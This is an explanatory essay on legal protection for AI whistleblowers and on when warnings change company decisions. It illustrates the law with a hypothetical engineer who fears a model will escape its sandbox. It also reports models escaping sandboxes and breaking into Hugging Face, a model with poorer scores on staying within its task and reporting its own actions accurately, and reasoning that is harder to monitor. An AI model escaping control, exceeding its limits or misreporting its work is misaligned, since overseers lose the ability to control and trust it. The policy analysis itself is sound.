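The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing law for staff at frontier AI companies, since most of them work in California. The section protects employees who report information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of federal, state or local law. It also covers employees whose job includes reporting violations, and those whose employer punishes them because it thinks they are about to report.

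SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, adds to this protection by creating new duties whose breach any employee can report under section 1102.5. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows that her company's published safety claims are untrue now has legal protection if she reports them to the state's attorney general.

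The second addition protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken a law. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

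- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

This protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that nobody yet knows which employees this definition includes. A court might include everyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or only the few people on a safety team who study catastrophes.

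Employees may not know whether SB 53 covers their company. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so. That same month *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), also listed Google and Anthropic.

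The bill became narrower in some respects as it went through the legislature. The first version covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Late amendments removed contractors and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes these changes for weakening safeguards that critics had sought. But "illusion" goes too far, because every employee could report additional violations, and the casualty threshold fell from more than 100 people to more than 50.

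A covered employee who sues under SB 53 benefits from the contributing-factor test, and a judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. It is less clear what money she could win. The Institute for Law & AI thinks she could claim damages under existing law, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and expects litigation over what relief is available. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large".

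### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, already protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law is broken. It sets no minimum number of casualties, and it covers former employees and individual contractors. But an employee normally has to try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, unless the danger is imminent or another exception applies. Illinois law uses a similar danger standard. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give New York employees more violations to report.

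The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The Directive protects contractors, volunteers and trainees as well as employees, and it covers reports of breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has run an online tool for whistleblowers since November 2025.

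Anyone can use the tool, but the law doesn't protect everyone who does. Kodama and Chen explain that the Directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report and still have to rely on California law if her company fired her. Her employer may also have promised not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI made this promise when they signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which Meta did not sign.

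### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let somebody steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. In May 2026, BillTrack50 showed no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee a year earlier. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

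In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried a quicker route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. As of August, Congress had not voted on the amendment. It usually settles the final text of the defence bill in December.

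The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June and still a draft in August, also has a part on whistleblower protection. Sayidali and colleagues approve of it, but with more reservations than they have about Grassley's bill.

Three broader bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them without mentioning whistleblower clauses. The bills could help whistleblowers even if they contain none. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and would place government evaluators inside the companies. An engineer in California who saw her company break one of those standards could report it under section 1102.5, because that section covers federal law, and she might be able to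 report it to an evaluator on site.

| Rule | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Belief required | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies; superiors; colleagues able to investigate | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit for damages; penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53, danger reports | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general; federal authorities; superiors; covered colleagues able to investigate | Reasonable cause | Court orders; legal fees; damages uncertain |
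| New York section 740 | Employees and individual contractors, present and former | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement; back pay; penalty of up to $10,000; punitive damages in some cases |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers, trainees | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act and other EU law | The company; authorities; the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds | Set by each member state; the employer must justify its action |
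| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, present and former | Violations of federal law; security lapses; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors; regulators; law enforcement; Congress | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement; double back pay; damages |

### An engineer who expects an escape

Suppose an engineer is about to test how well a new model can hack. The model will run in a sandbox, a computer system meant to be sealed off. She discovers that the sandbox connects to the internet through a server with an unrepaired fault, and she thinks the model is skilled enough to find it. Her manager wants to start the test tomorrow. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but her fear is reasonable, because OpenAI's models escaped in roughly this way before they broke into Hugging Face.

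In California, section 1102.5 protects her only if she can connect the fault to a violation. That may be a violation of her company's published framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. If the company promised in the framework that models with strong hacking skills would have no route to the internet, it is about to break that promise, and the section protects her whatever her job is. Her case is much weaker if the company promised only "appropriate safeguards".

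A company can limit what its employees can report by writing a vague framework. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, a comment on an early version of California's AI report, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned against protecting only people who report breaches of company policy, since companies would then have a reason to adopt weak policies. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees but not for everyone else.

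As a tester of dangerous abilities, she is probably a covered employee, and evading the developer's control is on SB 53's list. But she must also have reasonable cause to believe that the escape could hurt more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. If she expects the model to get into another company's servers to find test answers, the harm she expects is well below that threshold. She might argue that an escaped model could attack a hospital, but that argument depends on a series of guesses about what the model would do next. A colleague who maintains the servers and knows more about the fault than she does may not be a covered employee.

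She would be better off in New York, where she needs only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger is specific, since she can name the server and the fault. If the likely damage was to somebody's data, the company would dispute whether the danger was substantial and whether it was to public health or safety. She has probably met the requirement to warn her employer first, since she has already told her manager.

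In Paris, her case would depend on whether the company was likely to breach the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control. However, its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so the company could say that the Act does not yet apply to this one. The Code of Practice helps her more, because its promise against retaliation covers systemic risks from a signatory's models. But the Code is a commitment by the company, and she may not be able to enforce it in court as she could a statute.

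The words "failure to appropriately respond" in Grassley's bill may leave her unprotected, though the bill otherwise appears to fit her case well. If she reports the fault an hour after finding it, the company has not yet failed to respond. If it then assigns someone to watch the test and goes ahead, it can say that it responded. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Congress should delete the phrase because it makes a whistleblower prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. The phrase does reward companies that fix problems, but a company that has fixed a problem has no need to punish the person who found it.

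The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could allow theft, regardless of how the company responds. She could argue that her report qualifies, because a hole that lets a model copy itself onto an outside server might also let a stranger take the copy. This protection would also have fit the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI fired him partly over a memo warning that spies could steal its secrets.

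### A contractor, an outside tester, a biased model and a journalist

If the engineer were a contractor, neither California law would cover her, although she could argue that she was really an employee if she had worked full-time for one company for years. New York, the EU and Grassley's bill would all cover her. California's omission is serious because AI companies often hire contractors to look for faults in their models by attacking them.

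An unpaid outside tester has even less protection. The New York law and Grassley's bill cover only people the company pays for work. The EU Directive extends to volunteers, so it might protect someone in a company's official testing programme, but probably not an academic who examines a public chatbot on her own. The company can close her account, and Sayidali and colleagues note that a company could use its terms of service to remove a tester who has found something inconvenient.

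Staff at independent evaluators are in a similar position, because their employer is not the company whose model they test. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They compare the evaluators' situation with the early years of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, when the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the company itself. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries. AI legislation could avoid repeating that mistake, though requiring a written agreement would still leave out the academic.

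Suppose the engineer finds that a model sold to employers ranks women below equally qualified men. SB 53's danger provision doesn't protect her, because a biased ranking won't injure 50 people in a single incident. But section 1102.5 does, because discrimination in hiring is illegal. Grassley's bill would probably protect her too, because it covers violations of federal law in the use of AI. It would not cover conduct that violates only state AI laws, but Gitau and colleagues want to add such violations.

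So an employee who reports bias can be in a stronger legal position than one who reports a threat to thousands of lives, depending on the kind of bias. A chatbot that assumes nurses are women and surgeons are men may do harm without anybody having broken a law.

Telling a journalist is the riskiest choice in the United States, because none of the California, New York or proposed federal rules in the table lists the press as a recipient. A letter to a member of Congress may also fall outside SB 53's danger provision, which refers to "a federal authority" without defining it. California's two statutes don't name outside evaluators either, so whatever Tomek Korbak told METR would be hard to fit within them. Judge-made rules on wrongful dismissal might still help him.

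The EU Directive protects some public disclosures, such as those made after the authorities have received a report and failed to act in time, or when the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues recommend a similar rule for the United States and call it unprecedented there. It would be new for most private employees, but federal employees already have some such protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain overnight flights.

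### How serious a danger should be

The case for a catastrophe threshold is that it limits new legal duties to the worst dangers and reassures companies that employees won't report every disagreement. The Institute for Law & AI thought SB 53's protections were clearly drafted to minimise controversy. That may have been wise, since Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill the year before.

A threshold makes more sense for deciding which companies must publish safety plans than for deciding which employees may speak. Companies have lawyers and months to work out whether a rule applies, but an engineer who finds a faulty server has to estimate a death toll on her own, and she loses her protection if a court finds her estimate unreasonable. The limits also produce strange results. A model that might kill hundreds of people one at a time could fall outside SB 53 because the deaths would not come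 from a single incident. A model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital network could also fall outside it because a human directed the attack.

The "substantial and specific danger" standard avoids these problems. The law protecting federal employees has used it for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. But a researcher who tells the government that her company is moving too fast has probably not identified a specific danger, so the standard would not cover most of what Jacob Coxon said about the race to superintelligence, even if he had said it to a regulator.

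### False alarms

Any standard that protects people who give warnings before a disaster will protect some who turn out to be wrong. Most of these laws require a reasonable belief, so an engineer keeps her protection if she honestly misreads a test result that would have worried a competent colleague, but not if she invents one. Illinois requires only good faith, which protects more people who are sincere but careless.

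SB 53 sets a lower standard for using a company's anonymous channel than for protection from retaliation. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause. If she lacked reasonable cause and the company works out who she is, she could lose her job for a report that the law allowed her to make.

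False alarms do less harm when the report is confidential. If an engineer mistakenly tells a regulator that a server is faulty, a few people lose a few days checking it, but if she tells a newspaper, customers may leave before anyone has checked. This is a good reason to make official channels easy to use, and to protect public disclosure mainly when those channels have failed.

### Rewards and penalties

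The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and some people want rewards for AI whistleblowers too. Grassley's bill includes none. A reward could make up for a lost career, but it would work badly for many AI warnings, because a government collects penalties only when someone has broken a law. The engineer with the faulty server would get nothing for preventing an escape, and she might make more money by waiting until it happened.

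Rewards would also be small under present law. The largest penalty for one violation of SB 53's transparency rules is $1 million, so a reward at the SEC's top rate of 30% would be $300,000. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, so the reward would replace less than seven months' pay.

Larger penalties for retaliation might do more. Gitau and colleagues suggest fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be up to $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum. They also want the federal bill to protect equity explicitly and to forbid contracts that discourage reporting, as the SEC's rule does. For employees on visas, they propose a work permit and a stay of deportation for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. This would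 probably matter more to many engineers than a cash reward, since it's hard to pursue a lawsuit after having to leave the country.

How quickly the government handles complaints matters too. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. The Labor Department spent nearly four years investigating his retaliation complaint. Grassley's bill would also send complaints to the Labor Department first, but would let people go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

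### A government office for AI warnings

A protected report does little good if it reaches an official who can't understand it or act on it. California's attorney general receives reports of catastrophic risk but has no clear power to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient of employees' reports of danger, and it has no clear power to make a company change anything.

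Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure hotline or office, with procedures for passing reports to people who can use them. Laws on railways and trucking have long directed agencies to set up similar systems. An office with technical staff could have phoned the engineer's company that afternoon and asked about the server. The regulator that the late-2026 bills would create in the Commerce Department would be an obvious place to put it.

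The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers could reassure companies by protecting only disclosures made to such an office. That would reduce leaks, but employees would have no protected alternative if the office was slow, understaffed or too close to the industry. It seems better to make the office the easiest route while still protecting people who go to Congress or law enforcement. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, which should give some idea of whether anyone uses the state's system.

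### Trade secrets and national security

All the American laws and bills discussed here limit who may receive a report, and none includes competitors. That limit matters because, if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer and learn its training methods. Companies fear that a broad whistleblower law would let employees give away valuable information, but Wilson and colleagues say that there are few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets, and that an employee can often report the result of a safety test without explaining how the model works.

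The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives an employee immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Even if another law protected employees from dismissal for reporting danger, an engineer who showed a regulator the confidential design of a dangerous but legal system might still be sued for revealing it. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger.

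National security is a reason both to protect whistleblowers and to restrict where they take their information. Employees are likely to be the first to notice if a company's defences are too weak to keep foreign spies away from its models, and the government would want to know. But publishing the weakness would help the spies. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information from their proposed protection for public disclosures. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on.

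### Where employees can get advice

The engineer's rights depend on where she works, what her contract says, whom she tells and how she describes the problem, so she should speak to a lawyer before reporting anything outside the company. Kodama and Chen recommend speaking to one even before using an internal channel. Many whistleblower lawyers offer a free first consultation, and the US House of Representatives' whistleblower office keeps a list of support organisations.

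AIWI's Contact Hub connects employees with specialised lawyers, some of whom work for free, and sources of financial support. AIWI also offers defence grants for AI whistleblowers and guidance on digital privacy, which matters for anyone who might otherwise search for a lawyer on a company laptop.

Some employees first need to know whether their concern is technically sound. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them anonymously ask questions of independent experts, whom they help to choose, without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask how likely a model with certain skills would be to find a certain type of fault, without naming the model or the company. The expert might find her fear unfounded, which would spare her a false alarm, or share it, which would give her better grounds for calling her belief reasonable.

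## When warnings change decisions

Legal protection lets an engineer safely report a faulty server, but it doesn't make anybody listen. Even if the law protects her fully, her manager may still run the test the next morning.

### The counterfactual test

A warning has influence if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can rerun the same week with the warning left out, so in practice the question is how much the warning changed the odds:

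influence = P(change | warning) − P(change | no warning)

Suppose a tester reports, days before a medical chatbot's planned release, that it recommends adult doses for children, and the company postpones the launch. A hospital that was due to use the chatbot was already having doubts, so there was a 60% chance of a delay anyway. If the tester's report raised that to 90%, its influence was 30 percentage points. Both the tester who says she stopped the launch and a colleague who says it would probably have been delayed anyway are partly right.

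The test gives an odd result when two warnings arrive together. If two engineers separately report the same leak, and either report would have been enough to get it fixed, then by the test neither report had any influence, because the company would have fixed the leak without either one alone. It is more sensible to ask what would have happened if neither engineer had reported the leak, and to credit them jointly. Big decisions about AI often have several causes like this, such as a test result, a recent accident and nervous investors.

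Well-known cases can make warnings seem either less or more effective than they are. When a manager fixes a fault on the day a tester reports it, no journalist hears about it, so the public record leaves out many of the warnings that worked best. But a company that was going to drop an unpopular feature anyway can announce that it listened to its ethics team. The best evidence that a warning changed a decision is usually a record of what the company intended beforehand. Google had defended Project Maven until its staff objected, and OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign its exit terms until journalists published them, so there is fairly good evidence that neither company was already planning to change course.

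### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Beri and Baker drew a random sample of whistleblowers from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. They usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

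The typical whistleblower was about 45, well educated and successful in a large organisation. At least 90% were insiders, and roughly 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of between 43% and 57%, and helped the careers of at least 17%. Beri and Baker give ranges because their sources did not settle every case.

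Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Other research has also found that people turn to more independent recipients over time. But part of the pattern comes from how whistleblowers get onto Wikipedia's list. An employee whose boss solves the problem after one conversation has no reason to contact a newspaper, so she won't be listed.

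Beri and Baker acknowledge that all 30 reports succeeded, in the sense of having some effect on the wrongdoing. This makes the sample useful for learning what whistleblowers go through, but not why some succeed. For instance, at least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral motives, but the same may be true of people whose warnings failed. Beri and Baker also recognise that famous cases probably understate how many whistleblowers stay anonymous.

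The study suggests that success can be slow. In the 19 cases where continuing wrongdoing had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) sampled alleged frauds rather than whistleblowers. They drew 216 cases at large US companies from shareholder lawsuits over conduct between 1996 and 2004, excluding suits that looked frivolous. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

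Sometimes one source brings a scandal to light and another becomes famous for it. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues give that title to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. They were looking for the "initial force", which is close to asking whose absence would have changed events. They did not mean to belittle people who supply inside details once a scandal is under way.

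Their method can't count frauds that nobody discovered, or misconduct that a manager stopped before any shareholder sued. It also counts a fraud as found by the media if an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, so 17% may be too low.

Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and such cases are common in healthcare. Employees uncovered 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection employees gained under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act had any effect, although their data end only two years after Congress passed it. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

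Auditors' share of fraud discoveries rose from 6% to 24% after a 2002 standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The standard may not explain all of the increase, because the Enron and WorldCom scandals had also frightened auditors by then. Still, its size suggests that giving people a duty to look for problems can matter as much as making it safer to report them.

### Reports that stay inside the company

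In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly two million reports made through internal systems at more than 1,000 US companies. Such reports rarely become public. The data came from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's reporting software. Companies that received more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower.

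The two researchers gave more detail about an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation. The companies that used it more had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less.

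This is some of the best evidence that quiet warnings work, because it includes successes that outsiders never hear about. But it is only a correlation, and good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The companies with active systems were also older and more profitable, and those with weak governance tended to use their systems less. Still, the result is evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company, as was Edmondson's study of nurses.

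### What carries over to AI

Dyck and colleagues partly attribute employees' success to their access to information. Employees often learn of a fraud during their normal work, whereas an outsider has to go looking for it. An engineer who reads a model's logs every day has the same advantage over a regulator.

However, a fraud has already happened by the time someone reports it, and it leaves evidence such as a false invoice. Investors also react quickly. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, share prices fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the revelation, which helped confirm that the researchers had dated it correctly. A researcher who thinks next year's model will deceive its overseers has only tests of this year's model as evidence, and no market reaction to check her prediction against.

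Lawsuits are a poor measure of success for this sort of warning too, because a company that prevents a catastrophe leaves no injured party to sue it. Stubben and Welch studied hotline reports about matters such as harassment, theft and accounting. Their findings show that companies can learn from their staff, but not that a hotline would stop the release of a dangerous model. If the harm lies in the future, someone has to decide how bad a test result must be before the company acts on it.

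### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI had made part of that decision in advance. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

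In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

A threshold like this changes what an employee has to prove. Suppose a junior evaluator finds that a model can break into a well-protected web browser. Without a rule, she must persuade an executive that the finding is alarming enough to justify a delay. If there is a threshold, she only has to show that the finding may meet the definition, and it counts as much as if the chief scientist had made it. OpenAI also acted before it was certain that Astra was at the Critical level. It reached that conclusion on 1 September, after further tests in which the model had found unknown flaws in a browser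 and an operating system and combined them into working attacks.

The threshold was only one reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face breach, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" before the company took extra time over safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week pause in some training followed the breach, so it would probably have happened without the threshold. But OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools because of what it had determined on 7 August. Outsiders can't tell how many days each cause added to the delay.

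The rule also did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate worry that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The cybersecurity threshold did not cover this worry, and it did not prevent the release.

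Later that month, test results stopped a release altogether. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, summarised by Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, one of staying within the limits of its task and one of reporting accurately what it had done.

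This decision passes the counterfactual test more clearly than the August delay. OpenAI had a launch date, its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The company would have had little apparent reason to cancel the launch if the model had done well. But the results came after a summer of accidents, when Sam Altman had already endorsed slowing down, and the same scores might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

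It is less clear that a fixed threshold decided the matter. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a "trade-off" between keeping a model within its instructions and making it so cautious that it gives up too easily (Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). That sounds like a judgement about where to draw the line. The *Journal* did not identify the two evaluations, so readers couldn't check how far the model had fallen short. The news reports quoted Jain, but the people who ran the tests received no public credit for influencing the decision.

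Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected some people to dismiss OpenAI's announcement as publicity, but countered that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He objected that OpenAI alone judged whether its product was safe, even though it and its competitors had strong financial reasons to release their models. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults, and outsiders had to trust it to do so safely.

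A company can also withdraw its own rule. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead. In August it insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, days before OpenAI said it was pausing some work (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic may have been right both times. But an Anthropic researcher with a worrying result would now have to persuade the company to pause, which the old rule might have required. Companies can still be cautious without such a rule. For example, Anthropic initially offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations.

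### The follow-up to Gender Shades

The clearest measurement of change after a bias warning is several years old and concerns criticism from outside. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs. It named the companies when it published their error rates.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products. All three had released updates within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

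Amazon and Kairos give a rough idea of what would have happened without the audit. If the whole industry had been fixing the problem anyway, their programs should have been better too. Hardly any other warning about AI has a comparison group, though this one is imperfect. The first audit had not measured these two companies, so they might have been improving from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so they could have improved on similar pictures more than on others.

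Amazon's engineers could presumably have measured the same errors themselves. An internal report with those numbers might have worked equally well, but the study can't show that, because public embarrassment distinguished the three companies that improved.

### Conditions that go with influence

No study has compared AI warnings that changed a decision with similar ones that failed, so the evidence on why some warnings succeed comes from a few cases and from research on other industries.

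Outside pressure has the strongest support, mainly because of the Gender Shades comparison. Shane Jones's experience at Microsoft also fits, since the company blocked some of his example prompts only after he had written to a regulator and spoken to journalists. But cases without publicity mostly remain unknown, so this evidence probably exaggerates how necessary publicity is. Publicity is not always enough, either. Three months after Coxon's resignation, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

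Moderate evidence supports having a rule that turns a finding into a decision. OpenAI said its framework required it to slow down over Astra, and auditors found more fraud once a standard required them to look harder for it. In both cases, though, a scandal or an accident had also made people more careful at about the same time. A rule also helps only with the findings it covers, as the release of a model that was harder to monitor shows.

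Specific evidence probably helps, though the case for it is weaker than it looks. Error rates, successful attacks and offensive images all preceded changes to products. But Jones had given Microsoft specific examples for months with little effect, so detail alone is not enough. Specific warnings may also seem more influential than general ones only because their influence is easier to measure.

Corroboration is harder to judge because it usually comes with publicity. The thousands of Google employees who opposed Project Maven confirmed that the objection was widespread, but they also embarrassed the company. A tester who privately reproduces a colleague's result would be a better example, but outsiders seldom hear of one. There is a little evidence that companies should not dismiss second-hand reports. Kyle Welch wrote in Security Magazine that they had proved more credible than people used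 to think.

The evidence for an independent recipient is the weakest, though the argument is good: somebody with no launch date to meet should find it easier to take bad news seriously. But the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample may have gone outside only because their managers had ignored them, and OpenAI's own executives made the decisions about Astra. Independence also helps little without information. Auditors and the SEC together uncovered 17% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, no more than employees did, although finding fraud was much closer to the job of auditors and the SEC.

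### When the warning is wrong

A company that never delays a product unnecessarily is probably ignoring some real dangers. Suppose that a month's delay costs $100 million, that it would reliably prevent a disaster, and that the disaster would cost $10 billion. If p is the probability of the disaster, delaying is worthwhile when

p × $10 billion > $100 million

which means whenever the probability is above 1%. A company that delays every time the probability is 2% will find that about 49 of every 50 delays were unnecessary, but its policy will still have been right. Critics can't show that a company is too cautious just by counting its false alarms.

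These measures have drawbacks, however. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate users, including people who defend computer systems. If the fear of misuse is exaggerated, a hospital's security team may lose a tool that could have found a flaw before a criminal did.

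Mistaken warnings also make later ones less credible. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 because it might be dangerous, then released it in full nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The precaution did little harm at the time, but it gave sceptics an example to cite whenever a company calls its own product too dangerous to release.

Someone also has to sort the good reports from the bad. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. An accurate tip can go without an award, because an award requires a successful case with large penalties. But critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, which would be about 500 or more each per year. An AI office would need enough staff to avoid the same problem, and its staff would often have to judge predictions instead of records.

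In an early draft of their research, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government had increased detection without increasing frivolous suits. This only partly eases the concern that rewards attract bad reports, since filing a lawsuit takes much more effort than sending a message to a hotline. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do the most damage when they succeed. A company that expects punishment whether or not it follows the rules has less reason to follow them. Similarly, if unfounded alarms delayed releases by careful and careless developers equally, developers would have less reason to be careful.

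The harm done by a mistaken warning depends heavily on how quickly someone can check it. If the engineer is wrong about the server, a colleague might find that out in an afternoon, and the test can start a day late. A researcher who fears what a model will do after another year of training may ask for a much longer delay, and people may still not know at the end of it whether she was right.
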